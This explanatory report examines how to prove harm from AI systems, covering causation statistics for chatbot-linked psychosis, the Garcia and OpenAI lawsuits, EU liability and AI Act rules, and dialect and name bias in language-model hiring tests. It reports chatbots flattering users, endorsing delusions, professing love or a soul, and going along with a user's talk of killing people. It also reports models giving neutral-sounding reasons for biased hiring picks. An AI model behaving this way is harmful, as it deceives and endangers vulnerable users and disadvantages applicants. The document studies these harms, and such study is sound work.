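Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot heavily for a year and 10 of them develop psychosis, while in an otherwise identical group without the chatbot 4 people do. About 4 of the 10 would have fallen ill anyway, and the other 6 are extra. If you pick one of the 10 at random, the chance of picking an extra case is 6 in 10. More generally, let R1 be the risk with exposure and R0 the risk without it. Among N exposed people, N × R1 fall ill and N × R0 would have done so regardless, so the share of cases that are extra is

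(N × R1 − N × R0) / (N × R1) = (R1 − R0) / R1 = (RR − 1) / RR

where RR is the ratio R1/R0. In the example RR is 2.5 and the excess fraction is 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent. The fraction is exactly one half when RR is 2. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so it is natural to look for an RR above 2 before saying that an exposure probably caused someone's illness.

None of the studies above measured an RR for chatbots and psychosis. Buck and Maheux report an odds ratio of 2.56 between high psychosis scores and using AI several times a day, but it would be a mistake to use that as an RR. Doing so gives an excess fraction of 61 per cent. An odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of risks when a condition is common, and more than a quarter of these young AI users scored high. In the raw counts, 53 of the 113 most frequent users scored high (47 per cent), against 188 of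 the 732 others (26 per cent). That is a ratio of 1.8 and an excess fraction of 45 per cent. The choice of statistic is therefore enough to move the excess fraction from above 50 per cent to below it, and neither calculation establishes that heavy use caused the high scores or that a high score on a questionnaire amounts to illness.

Even when RR is estimated well, the excess fraction can understate how often an exposure plays a causal role, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins argued in the late 1980s. It leaves out cases that the exposure only brought forward. If Daniel would have fallen ill in September and the chatbot brought this forward to March, a study that counts cases at the end of the year would include him with or without the chatbot, so he adds nothing to the excess. If 10 heavy users fall ill during the year and 6 of them would have fallen ill that year anyway,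 RR is 1.67 and the excess fraction is 40 per cent. But if the chatbot also brought forward the illness of those 6, it contributed to all 10 cases.

Protective effects can also make the excess fraction understate the share of cases the chatbot caused. If the chatbot prevented 3 of the 6 cases that would have occurred without it and caused 7 new ones, the total is again 10 and the excess fraction 40 per cent, although the chatbot caused 7 of the 10. These situations produce the same case totals, so an RR below 2 does not show that the chatbot probably played no part in a given illness. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that data on outcomes alone don't determine the "probability of necessity", the chance that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure.

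Details about the patient can matter more than the ratio. An investigator would ask whether Daniel had symptoms before he started using the chatbot, whether he or the chatbot first suggested that he was a prophet, whether he had been sleeping, and whether the belief faded once he lost access. The 19-year-old turned to a chatbot after his diagnosis, so it can't have caused the onset, though it may have slowed his recovery. The case that a chatbot contributed to the onset is stronger for the 26-year-old woman, although stimulants and lost sleep are obvious competing explanations. The lawsuits over chatbot deaths raise the same questions, but investigators can't interview the people who died.

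### Net effects and single transcripts

A consequentialist also has to count the depressed people who improved with a chatbot and the lonely people who found company in one. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots can play a role in preventing suicide. Deaths that a chatbot prevented leave much less evidence than deaths that followed a conversation with one, and they don't lead to lawsuits, so the published cases will overrepresent harm. The trials, however, would have missed rare disasters. Because of these two gaps, a total based on the evidence so far would be unreliable.

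Researchers could get better evidence by assessing a very large number of people before they become heavy chatbot users, following them for several years, and linking their chat logs to their medical records with their consent. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that use chat logs, which the companies hold. Abrupt changes to a popular model would also provide evidence. If a company replaces a flattering model overnight and the flattery had been making people ill, new cases should fall in the following months.

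A rights-based critic needs much less evidence. One user in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, then went along with the idea of retribution. The chatbot told other users that it loved them or had a soul. If people have a right to truthful treatment from a company whose product they confide in, a single transcript like this is evidence that they didn't get it. That complaint doesn't depend on an RR, and it would stand even if the user would have fallen ill anyway. Whether the company is to blame also depends on what it knew, and its own test results would be better evidence of that than hospital records.

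## Chatbot lawsuits and the European liability directive: who has to prove it?

Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed federal dockets and state attorneys general's websites and found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. KQED reported on 1 December, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, that bereaved families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. Judges have mostly ruled on what claimants may try to prove, while European lawmakers have changed who bears the burden of proof.

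### The Garcia ruling

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. For ten months he had used Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, on which people chat with invented or famous characters. Google had supplied the company with computing power. Both companies asked for the case to be dismissed, and Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on their requests in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

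A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they support a plausible legal claim. Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball, and that a character urged him to come home to it moments before he killed himself. She also alleged that his therapist, who didn't know about the app, had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. At a trial, one side might have argued that the app caused those conditions and the other that they were a separate cause of the death, but Conway didn't have to decide between these explanations to rule on dismissal.

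She let most of the claims go ahead, including product liability, negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on her, partly because their conduct was directed at her son and Garcia wasn't present. Google stayed in the case because Garcia had alleged that it helped build the app and knew of the dangers.

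The product liability claims matter most for evidence. In a strict liability claim, the claimant has to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Character Technologies replied that its app was a service, not a product. American courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products, and one had refused to do so when a mother said that a video game had inspired her son's killer. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a claimant said that it had distracted a driver. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The product claims could therefore cover the missing age checks and reporting tools, but not remarks about suicide.

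The line between product and speech is hard to draw for a chatbot. Garcia also complained that the characters stammered and said "uhm" like people, a design choice made up entirely of words. Hilbert (2026) writes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that when the speech is the harm, "we lack a clear basis to distinguish product from speech". The distinction also makes causation harder to prove. Garcia would have had to show that her son would have lived if the app had checked ages or let users report a character, not just that he would have lived without the app. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects, but this was a reading of the complaint that no one had yet tested.

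The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive a chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

The court never returned to the question. Moen reports that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, and that on 15 October Garcia dropped the case with prejudice, so she can't bring it again. Three other family suits against the company ended the same way that month. Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket. A settlement is poor evidence of who was right, since a company may pay to avoid a trial it would have won. Because the case settled, no jury weighed whatever Garcia's lawyers had found in the company's files.

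### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if both statements are true, they don't settle the case. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still do serious damage in other messages, and someone who was already suicidal may have died sooner because of the chatbot.

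Early in 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate the Raines' suit with 11 others. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all 12 as wrongful death suits, but National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that some claimants allege psychological harm to themselves. Coordination means one court will handle the suits together, and does not indicate whether the allegations are true.

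Some of the allegations against OpenAI would be much easier to prove than others. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive. Doctors know that stopping such a drug can cause fatal seizures, so the parents mainly have to show that she followed the schedule and wouldn't have stopped otherwise. The plaintiffs in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University have to link ChatGPT to an injury caused by someone else's crime. In Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

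State governments have sued too, starting with Florida in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in these eight complaints, so they are closer to one set of allegations than eight independent ones. Moen found no ruling on any of the state suits.

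These suits rely on consumer-protection law, which generally lets a state seek penalties for deceiving the public without proving that the deception injured anyone. Garcia sued under Florida's version of that law as a private person, so she had to allege that the deception caused actual damage. To win, the families therefore have to prove harm, which the states may not have to do.

A Californian jury found that Meta and Google had built addictive social media platforms that damaged the mental health of a woman who used them as a child, according to *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). The companies were expected to appeal. Hilbert says that this verdict and the Garcia ruling both "refuse to let AI companies escape responsibility", but Conway's ruling only allowed Garcia to try to prove her case.

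### Proving it without the records

A standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before a court treats it as established. In most American civil cases, it is "more likely than not". The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence doesn't meet that standard, and it normally falls on the claimant. If jurors think a chatbot was exactly as likely as not to have caused a death, the family loses. Such ties are rare, and the burden matters much more when there is hardly any evidence. Claimants can't yet rely on statistics to show that a chatbot caused psychosis, because researchers haven't measured the excess fraction.

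The company may hold better evidence, such as safety tests, complaints from other users, and records of why it chose one design over another. This evidence is hard to get because a court won't order a company to hand over its records until the claimant shows why they are needed, and the claimant often can't show that without having seen them. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) call this a "Catch-22" in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*.

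They studied 13 cases or groups of cases, which they found through their own knowledge, a casebook, the news, citations and legal search tools. None concerned an injury caused by a chatbot. They also surveyed every proceeding they could find in which a criminal defendant asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that matches people to mixed samples of DNA. Courts declined to order its release in 21 of 24. In one of the exceptions, *State v. Pickett*, the defendant got access partly because another court had already ordered the code of a similar program released, and that code contained an undocumented choice that tended to overstate guilt.

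Getting access doesn't always help. A Texas teachers' union won access for its expert to examine part of the program that scored its members, but the expert couldn't reproduce a score because each teacher's score depended on the others'. In an Idaho case about disability budgets, the court ordered full disclosure, which revealed that the state had never tested its tool for accuracy or bias. That finding was useful, but a claimant can't know in advance whether the records will show damning test results or no testing at all.

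Cen and colleagues picked their cases by hand, so the cases can't show how often the Catch-22 defeats a good claim. Chatbot claimants may also start with more evidence than most, because the conversations are often still on a phone or in an account. A family can read what the chatbot wrote to their child, but they can't find out how often it wrote such things to others, whether the company knew, or whether a safer version was ready.

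Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges. First, the judge asks whether the claimant could prove the case with what they already have, and whether they could prove it with everything the company has. The test continues only if the answers are no and yes. Second, the judge compares the access requested with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if

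(benefit of requested access) / (risk of requested access) ≥ (benefit of baseline access) / (risk of baseline access)

Here "benefit" is roughly what it would cost the claimant to get equivalent access alone, and "risk" is the company's possible loss, weighted by its probability. The company may also offer a substitute that works as well, such as supervised testing instead of source code. Or it may keep its records secret and let the court assume they would hurt its case.

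Starting from the elements of the claim is sensible because it guarantees some access without allowing a search through everything. But the first step requires a judge to estimate what a claimant could prove from records that neither of them has seen, so the process is still partly circular. Comparing ratios of benefit to risk can also give odd results. Suppose that running the old version of a chatbot on a dead boy's conversations is worth $100,000 to his family and puts $10,000 of the company's money at risk, a ratio of 10. If the internal safety reports are worth $1 million and put $200,000 at risk, their ratio is only 5 and the request fails, even though their benefit exceeds the risk by $800,000, compared with $90,000 for running the old version.

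### What changes in Europe

The European Union has addressed the same problem through legislation. Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under a 1985 directive unless they are substantially modified after that date. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. It also covers products that a business supplies for free. India's consumer law, as Kumar and colleagues point out, doesn't cover free services, and many people use chatbots without paying.

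Suppose Daniel, the invented patient with psychosis, lives in the EU and used a chatbot released in 2027. He first has to show a kind of damage that the directive covers, such as death, personal injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that he didn't use for work. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a diagnosed psychosis should qualify, but loneliness or distress that no doctor would treat as an illness should not.

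Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses aren't enough by themselves for a claim under the directive. The 20 dialect speakers who lost payments because of a form-filling assistant would get nothing under it unless the months of appeals had made them ill, though they might still have a claim under another law.

Next, Daniel must show that the chatbot was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, and the needs of the people it is meant for. A better product doesn't prove a defect, so a newer model that endorses fewer delusions wouldn't alone win Daniel's case, although it might help show what safety he was entitled to expect.

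Daniel's lawyers can also expect the company to argue that a chatbot's answers are information. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot's medical advice. Daniel could reply that a chatbot writes its answers to each user as it runs, so a tendency to endorse delusions is a fault in the software. His reply seems stronger the more clearly he can show a pattern rather than one bad sentence, and he needs the company's records to show it.

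If Daniel presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. The company can also ask for evidence from Daniel, which might include his medical history.

Daniel must still prove damage, defect and causation, but he can rely on several presumptions. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose what it was ordered to, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typically consistent with the defect. Lawyers would probably argue over whether psychosis is typically consistent with a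 chatbot endorsing delusions.

A further presumption covers complicated cases. If Daniel still faces excessive difficulty proving his case after disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, he needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. How much this helps depends on where he sues, because the directive leaves the ordinary standard of proof to national law. Irish civil courts already ask what is more likely than not, so "likely" may not be much easier to show. German judges normally have to be fully convinced, so the presumption could decide the case there.

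The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that Daniel was delusional before he opened the app. It can usually also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped people whose claims depend on fault, including some claims of discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reads the two directives together as a sign that lawmakers recognise the disadvantage claimants face, but only one of them became law.

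### Reporting a death before proving its cause

The EU's AI Act requires less evidence of causation because the consequences of finding it are smaller. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the system "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, suspicion of a link is enough, and the provider must report within ten days of learning of the incident. Serious incidents include those that a system leads to only indirectly. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a system can require a report even though discrimination alone wouldn't support a claim under the liability directive.

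| Decision | What someone must show about the cause | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| American court lets a claim proceed | Alleged facts that make it plausible | The claimant can seek records |
| European court orders disclosure | Facts and evidence that make the claim plausible | The company hands over relevant evidence |
| Provider reports a serious incident | A link or a reasonable likelihood of one; after a death, suspicion | Authorities can look into it |
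| European court presumes causation in a complex case | Excessive difficulty and a likely link | The company has to rebut it |
| Court decides without a presumption | Proof to the ordinary standard | The company pays if the rest of the claim succeeds |

It makes sense for the test to vary like this, because a mistaken report takes up staff time and perhaps embarrasses the company, while a missing report may leave other users in danger. Reports also help to preserve evidence, since a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Most general-purpose chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, but developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

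### Should companies carry the burden?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi held that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which is one argument for moving the burden of proof to companies. A company can change a chatbot for everyone overnight, while a user who is losing touch with reality can hardly be expected to notice that it is flattering them. This is a good consequentialist reason to make companies pay for injuries their chatbots cause, but a weaker reason to presume that the chatbots caused them. A company that has to pay for illnesses it couldn't have prevented gains nothing by being careful, so a presumption improves safety only if careful companies can rebut it. A company that expects to need test results in court does at least have a reason to run the tests and keep the results.

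A rights theorist might argue that a company that endangers people for profit owes them an explanation when they get hurt, even if they have no claim to compensation. The legal philosopher Antony Duff draws a similar distinction between being answerable for something and being liable for it. A driver whose passenger is injured should explain what happened, but this doesn't mean the driver was at fault. The argument therefore strongly supports a duty to disclose information but offers rather little support for a duty to pay.

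The most persuasive argument for shifting the burden of proof to companies is that they control the records. Courts have long accepted something like it. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street, who couldn't find out what had gone wrong inside. The court held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence, and left the owner to explain it. That inference is weaker when a chatbot is blamed for psychosis, because people also become psychotic without chatbots, while barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

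The main objection to presuming causation is that companies will have to pay for harms they didn't cause. Suppose that 100 people sue, and that a chatbot caused the illness of 40 of them, but nobody can tell which 40. If claimants have to show that causation is more likely than not, they all lose, and 40 people wrongly go without compensation. If the court presumes causation and the company can't rebut it, they all win, and the company wrongly pays 60 of them. If the company's records clear it in 45 of those 60 cases, 15 mistakes remain, but if they clear it in only ten, 50 remain. Counting both kinds of mistake equally, the presumption leads to fewer mistakes only if the company can rebut more than 20 of the 60 false claims.

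A company's records can show what the chatbot wrote, what the company's tests found and whether it ignored a warning, all of which bear on whether the product was defective. They may also show that a user was already delusional in the first conversation. They can't show whether someone who was well then would have fallen ill anyway, and the company knows no more about that than the claimant does. Presuming a defect because a company withholds its records is therefore easier to defend than presuming causation because the science is difficult. Requiring the claimant to show that causation is likely should exclude the 100 claims in this example, if courts take "likely" to mean more than an even chance.

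Making companies pay for too many injuries would also affect people who never sue, since a company might withdraw a chatbot that helps most of its users. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman raises the possibility that lawsuits will "extinguish the AI industry" or, conversely, that early rulings like Conway's are giving claimants false hope. Neither has happened, and the European presumptions haven't yet been applied to a chatbot.

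### Believing people who say they were harmed

Before a court assesses a chatbot's records, someone has to decide how much to believe the person who says it hurt them. That person may suffer what the philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), calls testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker's word less credit than it deserves. Her main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whom a white jury convicts of rape despite clear evidence that he is telling the truth. The jury wrongs him both by sending him to prison and by refusing to treat him as someone who could know and report what happened.

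People with psychosis are especially exposed to this. A patient who says that a chatbot called him a prophet may sound as if he is describing a symptom. Doubting him isn't always prejudice. Bergson and colleagues found that some patients have delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and Fricker doesn't count an honest mistake as testimonial injustice. But a doctor can often check by asking to see the conversation. Dismissing the patient without looking, on the assumption that people with psychosis imagine things, would be a clear case of testimonial injustice.

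Her remedy is for listeners to correct for their prejudice, which doesn't require them to believe everything they hear. Users are usually the best witnesses to what they felt, how they slept and what they came to believe. Neither they nor anyone else is as well placed to know what would have happened without the chatbot. The same goes for users who say that a chatbot saved their lives. Someone who accepts every report of harm and dismisses every report of help, or the reverse, isn't correcting for prejudice.

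Listeners can also believe a company too readily. Fricker at first treated giving a speaker too much credibility as mostly separate from giving one too little, but the philosopher José Medina argued that the two are connected because people often judge one speaker's credibility against another's. The TrueAllele cases fit Medina's point. Several courts accepted the program largely because of validation studies, and the court in *Pickett* noted that the program's developer or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 studies.

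Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Anyone with the transcripts can check that number. Habib also believes the conversations convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. A word count can't confirm this, but Habib knew his son, so a court would have good reason to hear his testimony about how Mathias changed.

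## Dialect and hiring: does a biased output show that anyone lost out?

African American English (AAE) is a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Its grammar differs in regular ways from that of Standard American English (SAE). For example, speakers may use "be" for something that happens habitually, or leave out "is" and "are". Earlier studies found that landlords in mostly white areas offer fewer appointments to callers who sound Black, and that AAE speakers earn less than their SAE-speaking peers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) cite this work in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* and ask whether language models show the same prejudice. Their *Nature* paper is probably the best-known evidence that they do. The experiments involved no employers, applicants or courts, which makes them a good test of how much a biased output can show.

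### The matched-guise experiments

Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialects with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for text. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each with a translation into Standardized American English (SAE). One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each text into an unfinished sentence describing the kind of person who would say it, and measured how probable the model made various adjectives as the next word. The sentence never mentioned race. In a second version, the AAE and SAE tweets were not translations of each other. This comparison is less controlled but more realistic, since people who speak differently often also talk about different things.

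The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was a June 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4's top adjectives for speakers of African American English (AAE) included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it explicitly about African Americans, its adjectives included "passionate" and "intelligent". The adjectives that the models linked with AAE were less favourable on average than those that Americans chose for African Americans in a 1933 study. Larger models and models trained on human feedback showed less bias when the question named the group, but not when it presented only the dialect. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and a general dislike of non-standard writing doesn't seem to explain the results.

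They then tested the models' decisions about jobs and criminal cases. The models linked AAE more with jobs such as cook and guard, and SAE more with jobs such as professor and economist. The strength of a job's link with AAE accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in prestige between jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction over acquittal 68.7 per cent of the time for AAE and 62.1 per cent for SAE. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7 per cent of the time for AAE and 22.8 per cent for SAE.

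Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the details of these tasks are "constructed". They called the decisions "hypothetical" in the abstract of their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, but left that word out of the abstract in *Nature*. Their claim to have found evidence of "substantial allocational harms" is too strong, because nobody in the experiments lost a job or went to prison. They found a disposition in the models that could lead to allocative harm if an employer or a court relied on such a model and gave it text in dialect.

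### Newer models, and names instead of dialect

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found similar prejudice in three models from 2024. The models rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. When a model rated one tweet at a time, the SAE version usually got the better rating. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations for articulateness, a medium-sized effect, and close to zero for determination. When a model rated both versions together, most gaps grew, and the average effect for DeepSeek-V3 rose by 52 per cent.

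This finding matters for hiring because screening software often ranks applicants against one another. But employers don't choose between two versions of the same tweet, and a rating of "unsophisticated" may describe a message's casual style more than its author. Paid annotators wrote the SAE versions, which might simply be tidier. With some other versions of Llama, presenting both tweets together did not consistently widen the gap.

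Researchers have studied hiring more directly by adapting a method that economists use on employers, which is to send out fictitious résumés that differ only in the name. In a 2004 American experiment, résumés with typically white names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. A later study of 108 large firms found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 such pairs each, told them to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a yes or no. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. In the other 94 per cent of pairs, the name made no difference. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear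 gap. Two of those nine gaps were small enough to be due to chance, given how many models they tested. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias has reversed between generations, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

The bias a test finds can depend as much on the test's setting as on the model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found very little bias in simple tests of several leading models. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent. The differences always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, although every prompt told the model not to discriminate. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons, so a recruiter reading them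 would probably not have noticed the bias.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without names. Adding a name, whether Black, Hispanic or white, lowered one model's ratings of an underqualified candidate and raised another model's ratings of two of the résumés. Comparing only Black names with white names, without the nameless résumés as a baseline, would have missed both effects.

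The prejudice Hofmann and colleagues found may persist despite the results of these audits, because names and dialect are different cues and the same model can respond to them in opposite ways. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more than any other model that Gao and colleagues tested, yet in Kondapally and colleagues' experiment it rated tweets in AAE as less intelligent than their translations. An employer who audited it with names alone might conclude that it discriminates against white applicants and miss its bias against AAE. But most people write résumés in SAE, so hiring software may seldom receive text in AAE. The dialect is more likely to appear in a recorded interview or, as Hofmann and colleagues suggest, when software scans applicants' social media posts.

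### From a score to a lost job

A low score doesn't hurt an applicant until somebody acts on it. An employer may use scores to reject applicants automatically, to sort a list, or to give recruiters a number beside each name, which they can ignore. With automatic rejection, any bias in the scores carries over fully into the decisions. In the other two cases, the effect depends on how recruiters respond to the ranking or the number.

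The evidence suggests that recruiters often follow a tool's advice. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI that preferred some races to others. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who said they distrusted AI might still accept its advice, even when it was inconsistent. If recruiters follow a tool 90 per cent of the time and are otherwise even-handed, a 12-point gap between groups in its recommendations becomes a 10.8-point gap in their decisions. If they follow it half the time, the gap is 6 points. Human review may therefore do little to protect applicants,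 although participants in an experiment have no vacancy to fill and may take less care.

Some evidence from real hiring also favours the software. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) reports a field study by Pisanelli in which automated screening with a simple language model reduced the gap between men's and women's interview invitations by almost two-thirds, compared with recruiters who read the applications themselves. Women still lost interviews compared with a perfectly fair process, but they gained some compared with the recruiters whom the software replaced.

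None of these studies followed applicants through the whole hiring process and counted lost jobs. This is hard to do because most applicants for a job don't get it anyway. Suppose a prejudiced score keeps 100 qualified AAE speakers from reaching recruiters who would have hired four of them. On the counterfactual account, four people lost a job, and we may never know which four. Each of the 100 also lost a 4 per cent chance of being hired. That chance has some value, but philosophers disagree about whether losing it is itself a harm.

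Four other people presumably got the jobs, so a consequentialist who counts only employment will find no net loss, and will need to know who needed the work more and who would have done it better. Someone who thinks applicants have a right to be assessed without racial prejudice can object on behalf of all 100. A justice-based critic will object that the losses all fall on speakers of one dialect.

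An employer that uses software to score applicants could gather much better evidence than anyone has so far. It could hide the scores from recruiters for a random half of its applicants, then compare who got interviews and job offers in each half, by race and, where it has writing samples, by dialect. This would measure how the scores affect real decisions and show whether recruiters do any better without them.

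### The four-fifths rule

American law prohibits deliberate discrimination. It also restricts practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group without a good business reason, which lawyers call disparate impact. Under a rule of thumb adopted in 1978, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30 per cent of white applicants and 21 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio is 21/30 = 0.70, which is below 0.80.

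The ratio depends on where the employer sets the cut-off as well as on the model. If both groups' scores form bell curves with the same spread, and the average for Black applicants is 0.28 standard deviations lower, one cut-off produces the rates of 30 and 21 per cent. Moving that cut-off would change the ratio even if every score stayed the same.

| White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Ratio | Extra Black applicants rejected, per 1,000 |
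|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71.2% | 0.89 | 88 |
| 65% | 54.1% | 0.83 | 109 |
| 30% | 21.0% | 0.70 | 90 |
| 10% | 5.9% | 0.59 | 41 |

The last column shows how many more Black applicants would have been selected at the white selection rate. An employer that selects 65 per cent of white applicants satisfies the rule but turns away 109 extra Black applicants per 1,000, while one that selects 30 per cent breaks the rule but turns away 90. Comparing rejection rates instead of selection rates also reverses the order. Black applicants are 1.44 times as likely as white applicants to be rejected at the most lenient cut-off, but only 1.05 times as likely at the strictest.

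The gaps in the résumé audits can't be converted into ratios without knowing the acceptance rates. A gap of 2.12 points, like GPT-3.5's, gives a ratio of 0.96 if the model accepts 60 per cent of white-named candidates, but 0.79 if it accepts 10 per cent. Small samples also make differences harder to interpret. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 30 acceptances against 21 about one time in seven.

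The rule could also miss dialect prejudice. The law protects people by race, and many Black applicants don't write in AAE. Suppose a third of them do, and a tool selects 15 per cent of that group and 30 per cent of everybody else. The overall rate for Black applicants is then 25 per cent, and the ratio is 0.83. The tool passes, even though applicants who write in AAE are half as likely to be selected as everybody else.

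A ratio below 0.80 is therefore a reason to investigate a tool, but a ratio above it doesn't clear the tool. Neither result identifies anyone who would otherwise have got the job. An employer can defend a practice with a low ratio by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can respond by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well and exclude fewer people. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority, but private claimants can still sue.

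### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest test of these ideas is a suit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In May 2025 federal judge Rita Lin, of the Northern District of California, provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law go ahead, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

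The court has not decided whether the software discriminates. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the claimants permission to sue on behalf of much larger classes that could include millions of people. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments, several of which concern the links between a score and a lost job.

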